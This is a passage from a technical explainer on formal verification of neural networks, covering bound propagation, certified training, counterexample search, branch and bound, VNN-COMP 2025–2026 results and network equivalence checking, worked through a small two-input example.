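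This is lowest at the corner (0.5, 0.5), where it equals −0.25. At that corner z2 is 0, so the second neuron outputs 0, but the upper line allows 0.5. This overestimate of 0.5 equals the gap between the bound and the true minimum of 0.25.

Linear relaxation and zonotopes agree here because both use the same upper line for the second neuron. The full triangle would give −0.25 too. The bounds for other radii follow in the same way:

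| Method | Lower bound on f within radius r of (1, 1) | At r = 0.5 | Proves radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant (layer product, ℓ∞) | 1.25 − 4r | −0.75 | 0.3125 |
| Intervals | 1.25 − 4r | −0.75 | 0.3125 |
| Zonotopes | 1.25 − 3r | −0.25 | 0.4167 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.25 − 3r | −0.25 | 0.4167 |
| Exact minimum | 1.25 − 2r | 0.25 | 0.625 |

### Tuning the slopes

The rule for choosing α sets each neuron's slope separately, regardless of the property to be proved. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes repeatedly. At each step, it calculates a bound, works out how a small change in each slope would affect it, and moves the slopes in the direction that improves the bound. This is the gradient method used to train networks, except that it changes the slopes rather than the weights. Stopping early is safe because every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

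Suppose that x1 lies between 0.2 and 1.4 and x2 between 0.8 and 1.2, and the aim is an upper bound on f. The first neuron is on, and z2 ranges from −1 to 0.6. An upper bound on f needs the lower line of the second neuron:

f ≤ z1 − α·z2 − 0.75 = (1 − α)·x1 + (1 + α)·x2 − 0.75

This is largest at (1.4, 1.2), where it equals 1.85 − 0.2·α. Since u is smaller than −l, the simple rule sets α = 0 and the bound is 1.85. Increasing α lowers the bound, so gradient steps raise α to 1. The bound is then 1.65, which is the true maximum.

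In the robustness problem around (1, 1), however, tuning has no effect. The lower bound on f depends on the upper line of the second neuron, which l and u fully determine, so α-CROWN also returns −0.25. Tuning can help in a deeper network, because better slopes in early layers narrow the ranges of later neurons and so lower their upper lines. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, tunes the bounds of the intermediate layers together with those of the output.

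### Reading a failed bound

If the lower bound is negative, the verdict from the bound alone should be "unknown", because the network may still be safe. Intervals and linear relaxation both give negative bounds at r = 0.5, where the property holds, and at r = 0.65, where it fails (−1.35 and −0.70). The size of a negative bound doesn't show whether the property holds either, since intervals give −0.75 in a case where f is robust and linear relaxation gives −0.70 in a case where it isn't.

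The verifier can next run the network on the input where the bound is lowest, which takes little compute. With linear relaxation, this input is the lower left corner of the square. At r = 0.5 the corner is (0.5, 0.5), where f = 0.25, so it is not a counterexample. At r = 0.65 it is (0.35, 0.35), where f = 0.70 − 0 − 0.75 = −0.05, so it is a counterexample and the verdict changes from "unknown" to "violated". If no such test finds a counterexample, the verifier can look for a tighter bound or split the problem into cases by branch and bound.

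The same caution applies to certified accuracy, where a low figure may reflect the method as much as the network.

### How depth and radius loosen the bounds

The running example has only one hidden layer, and intervals already lose half of the radius. In deeper networks the errors multiply. Before its ReLUs, the first layer of f turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). Applying this step twice gives (2·x1, 2·x2), so if each input can change by r, each output can change by 2r. Intervals give 2r after the first step and 4r after the second. Every further pair of such layers doubles the true range and quadruples the interval, so after ten layers the interval is 32 times too wide. This calculation involves no ReLUs, so the whole loss comes from treating the two outputs of each layer as independent when they depend on the same inputs.

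Zonotopes and linear relaxation handle these ten layers exactly. They lose precision only at unstable neurons, but that loss also builds up. A gap at one neuron widens the ranges in the next layer, which makes more neurons unstable and each relaxation less precise. If a neuron's input ranges from −w to w, the triangle has an area of w²/2, so doubling the range makes the area four times as large.

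A larger radius has a similar effect because the ranges start wider. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that incomplete verifiers fail more often as networks get deeper and radii get larger. The Lipschitz product has the same weakness with depth, because each layer whose constant exceeds 1 increases it.

### Training networks so that bounds are tight

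Another approach is certified training, which adjusts the network's weights so that simple bounds work well. Without it, bounds prove almost nothing, even about networks that resist attacks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks of radius 2/255. It classified 72.41% of test images correctly and withstood a standard set of attacks on them. But when they ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, the tool proved none of them robust. Most of the 72.41% may be robust, but nobody has proved it.

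Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the network gives a low score to the right class. If the right answer is A, the usual loss for f is ln(1 + exp(−f)), which is 0.25 at (1, 1). Adversarial training, which Melis and colleagues used for that network, searches the region for the input with the largest loss and trains on it. Within radius 0.5, the lowest value of f is 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.58. The search may miss this worst input, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training computes the loss from the verifier's lower bound on f. Intervals give a bound of −0.75 and therefore a loss of 1.14, which is an upper bound on the worst loss. Gradient steps on the weights then reduce this upper bound.

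A network can reduce the interval loss by avoiding cancellations. For example, q(x) = ReLU(2·x2) − 0.75 equals f wherever x1 is at least as large as x2 and both are positive. Interval bounds are exact for q, and they prove it stable around (1, 1) for every radius below 0.625. But q ignores x1. At (0.1, 0.5), f gives −0.15 and classifies the point as B, while q gives 0.25 and classifies it as A. If B is correct there, q is wrong. Real networks show a similar tradeoff between tight bounds and accuracy on a larger scale.

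Researchers have found that training with tighter bounds produces worse networks. Intervals are the loosest of the usual relaxations, yet they give the best results. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity. With tighter relaxations, a small change in the weights can make the loss jump, which disrupts gradient steps. After training, verifiers use tight bounds and branch and bound.

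Training on the interval loss alone restricts the network too much, so current methods mix it with an attack-based loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two. SABR calculates intervals only over a small box around an input that an attack has found. The resulting loss is no longer a true upper bound on the worst loss, but it trains better networks. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues at radius 2/255, pure interval training reached 67.49% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 55.99% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 78.82% and 64.41%. An unsound training loss does not make the certificates unsound, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

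Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network already trained adversarially. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to match the teacher's confidences even when an attack has altered the image. CC-Dist, from De Palma, trains it to match the numbers the teacher computes just before its last layer. Both methods keep the interval loss. The teachers themselves are hardly certifiable. In a test on 500 images at 2/255, De Palma certified 1.2% of them for the teacher and 64.4% for the network trained with it.

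The best results on CIFAR-10 from the 2025–2026 literature are below. The radius is the largest change in any colour value.

| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2026 competition network | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist (mean of six runs) | 81.59% | 64.43% | De Palma |
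| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| 8/255 | 2026 competition network | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist (mean of six runs) | 55.18% | 35.05% | De Palma |

SortNet is an older design that does not use ReLUs. It is built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so an image's margin directly gives a robustness certificate. De Palma takes SortNet's lead at radius 8/255 as a hint that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at large radii.

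The AD-CERT network for 2/255 has a clean accuracy 9.46 percentage points below that of its teacher, which has the same architecture, and at 8/255 the difference is 19.86 points. But far fewer images remain undecided. At 2/255, the attacks failed on 68.39% of images and the verifier certified 65.08%, so only about 3% are neither broken nor certified. Clean and certified accuracy are both lower on harder tasks. On a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, CC-Dist reached a clean accuracy of 28.62% and a certified accuracy of 14.12% at a radius of only 1/255.

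Small differences between rows in the table mean little, because the results come from different verifiers and time limits, and every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that reporting a single setting per method has distorted comparisons. They searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs and often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures. After this tuning, the progress of recent years looked smaller than the original papers suggested, especially at larger radii. The figures for 8/255 fit this conclusion. Pure interval training, the oldest of these methods, reaches a certified accuracy of 35.28%, about half a point below AD-CERT, although its clean accuracy is five points lower.

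Results for ℓ2 look better but concern a different region. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists an earlier Lipschitz network with a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a certified accuracy of 76.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. With 3,072 inputs, the largest cube that fits in a ball of that radius has a radius of only 0.65/255, so the 76.6% can't be compared with the figures in the table. At 108/255, where the ball contains a cube of radius about 1.95/255, the same network has a certified accuracy of 53.3%. Its training set included extra images from an image generator, which help but with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of these networks, cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy.

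## Settling the cases that bounds leave open

In the square of radius 0.5 around (1, 1), linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.25 on f, although the true minimum is 0.25. To close such a gap, a verifier divides the problem into cases that are easier to bound. The number of cases can grow very quickly, so most tools first search for a counterexample, then compute bounds, and split the problem only if the property is still open.

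### Searching for a counterexample

A gradient attack starts at some input in the region and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers f. The usual version is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it raises or lowers each coordinate by a fixed amount, whichever would reduce f, then moves any coordinate that has left the region back to the region's edge.

In the square of radius 0.65, an attack might start at (1.2, 0.9). Since x1 is larger than x2 there, f equals 2·x2 − 0.75 and depends only on x2. With a step of 0.3, x2 falls to 0.6 and then to 0.35, the edge of the square. f falls from 1.05 to 0.45 and then to −0.05, so the attack has found a counterexample.

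An attack takes little compute because each step runs the network forwards and backwards just once, but it can miss counterexamples. Let x1 lie between 0 and 1.5 and x2 between 0.5 and 1. From (1.2, 0.8), the attack lowers x2 to 0.5 and gets stuck at (1.2, 0.5), where f = 0.25 and small changes to x1 have no effect. It misses the counterexample at (0, 0.5), where f = −0.25. An attack that starts at (0.3, 0.8) reaches this input in one step, which is why tools restart from many random points. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark whose proposers ran 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each to remove images with counterexamples.

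SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, shows how far a verifier gets without splitting. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and leaves the property undecided if all three fail. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. On a benchmark from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as the winning tool, but proved no properties, while the winner proved 127. The benchmark's proposers had removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove, which partly explains the lack of proofs. Still, on both benchmarks splitting added far more proofs than counterexamples.

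### What NP-completeness implies

Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete because such a network can encode logical puzzles. In the 3-SAT problem, a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

then outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting the outputs of all such neurons from 1 gives a first network output that equals 1 only if every clause is true.

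The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output has to exclude these. For each variable x, the expression

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these expressions. An input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0 is therefore a solution to the puzzle. With v variables and c clauses, the network needs c + 2v hidden neurons, the same number as in SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark that encodes random 3-SAT formulas in this way.

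Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can settle every instance in polynomial time. It is also harder to document that a property holds than that it fails, because a proof that it holds may have to list an enormous number of cases, and nobody knows a general way to shorten such proofs.

These statements concern the worst case. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and so about 10^90 on/off patterns. In the original experiments, times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner needed only about two seconds for many of them. Tools can avoid checking every pattern because most don't occur in the region being checked, and a good bound eliminates many of the others together. Four tools also solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, although the largest had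 only 100 variables.

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the total number, but it depends on how someone writes the network down. In the square of radius 0.5 around (1, 1), the first neuron of f is always on, and its output equals

2 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) − ReLU(2 − x1 − x2)

If we replace the neuron with this expression, f keeps the same values throughout the square but has three unstable neurons instead of one. The Relusplitter benchmark uses the same idea to turn existing networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify.

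### One split settles the example

The only unstable neuron of the original f in this square is the second, whose input is x1 − x2. Splitting on its sign gives two cases:

- If x1 ≤ x2, the neuron is off and f = x1 + x2 − 0.75. The minimum is 0.25, at (0.5, 0.5).
- If x1 ≥ x2, the neuron is on and f = 2·x2 − 0.75. The minimum is again 0.25, along the lower edge of the square.

Every input belongs to at least one case, so f is at least 0.25 throughout the square. This proves that f is locally robust at (1, 1) with radius 0.5. For any radius r up to 1, both halves give the exact minimum of 1.25 − 2r, so the same split proves robustness for every radius below 0.625. The split also proves that f never falls below −1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 2, since each half then has a minimum of −0.75.

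When a network has hundreds of unstable neurons, the verifier has to choose which ones to split, in what order, and how to rule out combinations without examining each one. Exact methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### SMT solving

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a formula that combines logical choices with arithmetic has a solution. A ReLU with input z and output a becomes the formula "either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0". A general-purpose solver picks one side of each "or" and uses the standard simplex algorithm to solve the resulting linear constraints. As Albarghouthi explains, the number of simplex runs can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

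*Reluplex* (2017) presents a version of simplex that handles ReLUs directly and postpones splitting. The algorithm always holds a value for every variable, even if some of these values break a constraint, and repairs one violation at a time. Suppose the query asks for an input in the square with f ≤ 0, and let a2 be the output of the second neuron. A run could go as follows:

1. The algorithm starts at (0.5, 0.5), where f = 1 − a2 − 0.75. It treats a2 as a free variable and sets it to 0.25, which makes f equal to 0. All linear constraints now hold.
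2. The ReLU constraint does not hold, because the neuron's input is 0 and its output should also be 0. The algorithm raises x1 to 0.75, so that the neuron's input becomes 0.25 and matches a2. This also raises the output of the first neuron, and f becomes 0.25.
3. To bring f back to 0, the algorithm raises a2 to 0.5, which breaks the ReLU constraint again.
4. After several repairs of the same neuron, the algorithm splits the query into the cases x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≥ x2. Simplex finds no solution in either case, so the property holds.

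If all the constraints ever hold at once, the current values of x1 and x2 are a counterexample. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), many ReLUs never need a split, which makes the method efficient in practice. *Reluplex* reports results for ACAS Xu networks, which were ten times larger than those earlier methods could analyse.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also handles other functions made of linear pieces, such as the maximum of several numbers. It tightens the bounds on each neuron before and during the search and can divide a query among several processors.

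NeuralSAT adds a technique from logic solvers, conflict-driven clause learning. If the tool shows, for example, that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 8 both on, it records this as a rule and can then skip every later case where both are on.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To express a ReLU network in this form, one gives each unstable neuron a variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, four constraints define its output a:

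- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·δ
- a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z, so a must equal z. With δ = 0, the third becomes a ≤ 0, so a must be 0. A stable neuron needs no δ, because its output either always equals its input or is always 0.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, and the solver minimises x1 + x2 − a − 0.75. It usually starts by letting δ be any number between 0 and 1. The last two constraints then let a be as large as 0.5·z + 0.5, which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. The minimum is therefore −0.25, with δ = 0.5. Since 0.5 is not a whole number, the solver tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately and gets 0.25 both times.

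Tight values of l and u can greatly shorten the solver's search. If a careless calculation gave −4 and 4 instead of −1 and 1, the four constraints would still be correct, but the first minimum would drop from −0.25 to −1.75. In a network with many neurons, the solver would have to try far more values of δ to compensate. α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2025 and 2026, uses mixed-integer programming only on smaller networks and first computes l and u with α-CROWN.

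### Branch and bound

Both methods above split cases and discard those that cannot contain a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a form of branch and bound in which a loose test for solutions takes the place of a lower bound. Newer verifiers use the following loop:

1. Take an open part of the problem and compute a lower bound on the output.
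2. If the bound is positive, close this part.
3. Otherwise, test the input at which the bound is lowest, or run an attack. If this finds a counterexample, stop.
4. If the part is still open, choose an unstable neuron and split the part into "on" and "off" cases.

The loop must end because the network has finitely many neurons. Once every neuron in a part is fixed, the network is linear there, and a linear program finds its exact minimum.

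Solving a linear program for every part would be slow, and linear programming solvers make poor use of graphics processors (GPUs). β-CROWN instead adds the split conditions to the backward calculation used in linear relaxation. This calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a GPU can bound many parts at once.

Suppose that x1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and x2 between 0 and 1.2, and consider the part where x2 ≥ x1. There f = x1 + x2 − 0.75. Over the whole rectangle the minimum of this expression is −0.15, at (0.6, 0), but that point does not belong to the part. To take the condition into account, β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of x2 − x1, which is never negative in this part:

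f ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.75 − β·(x2 − x1) = (1 + β)·x1 + (1 − β)·x2 − 0.75

This bound is valid for every β ≥ 0. At β = 0 its minimum over the rectangle is −0.15, and at β = 1 it is 2 × 0.6 − 0.75 = 0.45, which is exact. The tool finds a good β with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for its slopes. It can then close this part and search only the other one, which contains the counterexample (0.6, 0).

Cutting planes tighten the bounds further. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes some points from the relaxation without removing any real counterexample. BICCOS, one of the methods in α,β-CROWN, derives such inequalities from parts that it has already closed. If no counterexample has neuron A on and neuron B off, then every counterexample satisfies δ_A ≤ δ_B. A learned rule in NeuralSAT would exclude the same combination, but the inequality also tightens the relaxation while δ_A and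 δ_B are still fractions.

For the 2025 competition, the same team added Clip-and-Verify, which shrinks a part by cutting away pieces that cannot contain a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report the team's statement that this can more than halve the total time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a control system is stable.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

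A verifier can also divide the region itself. If we cut the square of radius 0.5 in half at x1 = 1, linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.08 for the right half and −0.08 for the left. Cutting the left half again at x1 = 0.75 gives bounds of 0.05 and 0.10, which completes the proof. This takes two cuts instead of one neuron split. As the radius approaches 0.625, the minimum approaches 0 and the rectangles near the lower left corner must get smaller and smaller, while a single neuron split is still enough.

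Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons depends on how many inputs the network has. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and halving the range of one of them can make many neurons stable at once. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of every input would create 2^3072 boxes, and halving the range of a single colour value usually has little effect on the bound. Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs in networks with few inputs and neurons in networks with many inputs. PyRAT roughly follows this rule, while CORA splits both at the same time.

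Cutting the region works with any activation function. Splitting neurons into "on" and "off" cases works for ReLUs, but a smooth function such as the sigmoid, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, has no such cases. GenBaB, another component of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to smooth functions. It can divide a neuron's input range into intervals on which a linear relaxation fits more closely.

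### Choosing the next split

A poor choice of neuron creates two parts almost as hard as the original. Suppose a lower bound has to rise by 1 in every part. If each split raises it by 0.1, the search goes 10 levels deep and ends with 1,024 parts. At 0.05 per split, it needs 20 levels and about a million parts.

A simple score estimates how much each neuron loosens the bound. For an unstable neuron with a negative weight, the upper line exceeds the ReLU by at most −u·l/(u − l), and the score is this maximum gap times the size of the weight. In the example the score is 0.5, and the split improves the bound by the same amount. The score is easy to compute for all neurons, but it ignores the effect of a split on later layers. A verifier can choose more carefully by computing the new bounds for several high-scoring neurons and splitting the one that gives the best result. This takes more computation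 per split but can still save time overall.

The order in which a tool examines the open parts matters mainly when the property is false, because the tool can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, whereas a proof has to close every part. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, draws on Monte Carlo tree search to choose which part to examine next. This method, also used in game-playing programs, divides its effort between promising parts and those it has rarely examined.

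### Reusing earlier work

Engineers rarely verify just one property of one network. They may try several radii or check the network again after changing its weights. Incremental verification reuses results from earlier queries to answer later ones faster.

A proof for radius 0.5 around (1, 1) also covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at radius 0.65 also rules out every larger one. A verifier can therefore search for the largest safe radius by repeatedly testing the midpoint between the largest proved radius and the smallest refuted one.

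After a change to the weights, the old proof is no longer valid, but the splits that it used are often still good ones. The network g differs from f in one weight, so a verifier can start by splitting on the sign of g's second neuron. If this neuron is off, g is at least 0.25 in the square of radius 0.5. If it is on,

g = 0.1·x1 + 2·x2 − 0.75

which is at least 0.30. The verifier has proved that g is locally robust without first computing a bound for the whole square, which would have been −0.20 and therefore useless. In a proof with thousands of parts, it can likewise skip all the intermediate bounds that failed before and go straight to the final parts. If the change has made one of these parts unprovable, the verifier splits it further.

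The new network needs a new bound for every part, or the result could be unsound. A learned rule or cutting plane that holds in one region also holds in any smaller region, but it may fail in a larger one, for a different property, or after the weights change.

### Results of VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems and on machines of equal cost. In 2025, each team chose one of three types of cloud computer. One had 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two had fewer processors and a GPU. The time limits for a benchmark's instances could total at most six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, whatever the number of instances.

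In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the organisers presented its results in July 2026. The table shows the regular-track results for all the tools from 2025 and for Vibecheck, which was new in 2026.

| Tool | Score 2025 | Solved 2025 | Score 2026 | Solved 2026 |
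|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1055.5 | 1,776 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |

In both years, the organisers concluded that the best tools combine linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. Vibecheck also works this way. Developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It came second in both tracks, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the regular track.

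The results for individual benchmarks show what makes a problem hard. These figures from Ladner and colleagues give the number of instances that each of the top three tools solved in 2026:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
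| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters and the largest network in the competition. This result does not show that verifiers can handle every network of this size. Some of the properties allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to the whole image. When only a few pixels vary, most neurons in the early layers stay constant, which leaves the verifier much less to analyse. The time limits were also generous, averaging 20 minutes per instance.

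The vision transformers have roughly 2,000 times fewer parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of their instances. Transformers multiply input-dependent quantities together and pass some of them through softmax, so they are not piecewise linear as ReLU networks are. Every colour value could change by up to 1/255, and the time limit was 100 seconds. The proposers had also removed images that were easy to attack or easy to verify. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the difficulty comes from the architecture alone, but parameter count clearly does not predict difficulty.

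Verification can run out of time even on ReLU networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen had run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of the six networks used in the certified-training benchmark, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, and 14% did for one of the wider networks. The benchmark deliberately includes many of the slow instances and timeouts from these runs. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the benchmark's 60 instances and Vibecheck solved 33.

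### What the scores leave out

A score measures performance on a particular selection of problems. Participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team, for instance, proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks. Developers may also tune their tools for each benchmark, so someone who runs a tool with its default settings on a new network may get worse results. NeuralSAT's developers, however, say that it needs no tuning.

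Scores from different years are not comparable either. The total for α,β-CROWN rose by half between 2025 and 2026, but so did the number of regular benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark always gets 100, so if every tool improves equally on a benchmark, no score rises. Speed doesn't affect the score as long as a tool finishes within the time limit.

The penalty can change a tool's overall ranking. On the safeNLP benchmark in 2026, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances, but 86 penalties reduced its score there to zero. If it had returned "unknown" in those cases, it would have finished third overall, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

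A tool can earn points for a correct answer that it has not proved. SobolBox samples the region, searches near the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, but the organisers accepted 1,122 of them in 2025. In 2026 SobolBox answered all 32 instances of TLLVerifyBench correctly and got the same full score as α,β-CROWN, although it had proved none of the 20 properties that hold.

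## Proving that two networks agree

The verifiers described so far analyse one network at a time, so checking ε-equivalence with them requires joining f and g into a single network. The joined network feeds the same input to f and g, and its last layer computes g − f. If a verifier proves that this output stays between −ε and ε throughout a region, f and g are ε-equivalent there. A complete verifier eventually settles any such query, but it starts from very loose bounds and may need a great many splits to tighten them.

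### Why joined networks give loose bounds

In the square of radius 0.5 around (1, 1), the true value of g − f lies between 0 and 0.15. Interval propagation puts f between −0.75 and 2.25 and g between −0.6 and 2.25, so it allows a difference of up to 2.25 + 0.75 = 3, which is 20 times the true maximum. To reach this difference, f would have to be at its lower bound and g at its upper bound at the same input.

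Zonotopes do better because both halves of the joined network share the noise terms of x1 and x2. The two copies of ReLU(x1 + x2) are always on and cancel exactly. The second neurons, ReLU(x1 − x2) in f and ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2) in g, are both unstable, and each adds a noise term of its own. The result is

g − f = 0.06 + 0.05·e1 − 0.03·e2 + 0.25·e3 − 0.23·e4

which ranges from −0.50 to 0.62. Almost all of this range comes from e3 and e4, the relaxation errors of the two second neurons. These neurons compute nearly the same function, so their true errors nearly cancel, but the zonotope lets each error vary independently.

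The bounds stay loose even if the two networks are identical. When f is joined with an exact copy of itself, the difference is always 0, but intervals give a range from −3 to 3 and zonotopes give one from −0.5 to 0.5. Paulsen, Wang and Wang ran this test on existing verifiers in *ReluDiff* (2020). DeepPoly could not prove that a network equals itself, and more time would not have helped because it never splits the problem. ReluVal, an interval-based tool that splits the input region, timed out after several hours.

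### Exact search over both networks

Exact methods avoid these errors by fixing which neurons are on in both networks. MILPEquiv (2020) writes the two networks as one mixed-integer program, with a variable δ for every unstable neuron in either network. In the example, the solver maximises a − b, where a and b are the outputs of the second neurons of f and g. Its bound is 0.575 while δ can take fractional values. It then splits on f's neuron. If this neuron is off, a is 0 and the difference can't be positive. If it is on, a equals x1 − x2 and b is at least 0.9·x1 − x2, so the difference is at most 0.1·x1 ≤ 0.15. A similar split on g's neuron shows that the difference is never negative.

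The program compares only the outputs, so the two networks can have different numbers of layers and neurons. However, the solver has to search over the unstable neurons of both. Teuber and colleagues noted in 2021 that MILPEquiv worked well on small instances, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64 inputs and a combined 84 ReLU neurons.

Their own tool, NNEquiv, also accepts networks with different structures. It uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes except that linear constraints can link the noise terms. NNEquiv passes the input region through the first network and splits it wherever a neuron is unstable. It then passes each piece through the second network and splits it again where necessary. On every final piece, both outputs are linear functions of the same input, so a linear program can find the largest difference.

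In the example, f splits the square along the line x1 = x2. Above this line the second neuron is off in both networks, and their outputs are equal. Below it, g's neuron can be on or off, so NNEquiv makes another split along x2 = 0.9·x1. The largest difference is 0.15 in both lower pieces.

One of these pieces is the strip between the two lines, which covers about 10% of the square. If the altered weight were 0.9999 instead of 0.9, the strip would cover only about 0.01%. Teuber and colleagues warn that such nearly identical neurons can double the number of splits and create regions so small that linear programming solvers become unreliable, so they recommend other tools for networks that differ only by rounding.

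Splitting at every unstable neuron is also slow. On nine pairs of networks, the exact version of NNEquiv took 54,390 seconds in total. A faster version, which encloses many neurons in zonotopes and splits only if the property is still undecided, took 1,553 seconds. It is hard to decide when to stop splitting, because a relaxation error in an early layer can make a later neuron look unstable when it isn't, and splitting on that neuron achieves nothing. With perfect knowledge of when to switch from splitting to zonotopes, the same method would have taken 635 seconds.

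NNEquiv proved ε-equivalence for four pairs of ACAS Xu networks in at most 327 seconds each, while MILPEquiv exceeded the three-hour limit on three of them. The second network in each pair was either a retrained copy of the first or a smaller network trained to imitate it. MILPEquiv was faster on four of the five pairs of digit classifiers. NNEquiv was much better at refuting equivalence. With two minutes per query, it found 890 of 900 counterexamples, while the better of two MILPEquiv versions found 315.

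### Carrying the difference through the layers

Differential verification bounds the difference between corresponding neurons in every layer, instead of subtracting the outputs at the end. Let D be the value of a neuron in f minus the value of the corresponding neuron in g. At the input, D is 0 because both networks receive the same x.

Suppose that D is known for one layer and that the next layer has weights W_f and biases b_f in f, and W_g and b_g in g. Let a_f and a_g be the outputs of the current layer, so that a_f = a_g + D. Before the ReLU, the new difference is

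W_f·a_f + b_f − (W_g·a_g + b_g) = W_f·D + (W_f − W_g)·a_g + (b_f − b_g)

The first term carries the difference from the previous layer forward. The second adds the weight difference multiplied by the outputs of g. If the networks are identical, every term is 0 in every layer, so a single pass proves that they agree.

The only weight that differs between f and g in the example connects x1 to the second neuron. The difference entering this neuron is

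(1 − 0.9)·x1 = 0.1·x1

which lies between 0.05 and 0.15 in the square of radius 0.5. All other differences before the ReLUs are 0.

The ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so ReLU(z_f) − ReLU(z_g) always lies between 0 and z_f − z_g. The difference after the second neuron's ReLU is therefore between 0 and 0.15. The output layer gives this neuron a weight of −1 in both networks, so f − g lies between −0.15 and 0. This proves ε-equivalence with ε = 0.15 without any splits, and no smaller ε would be correct.

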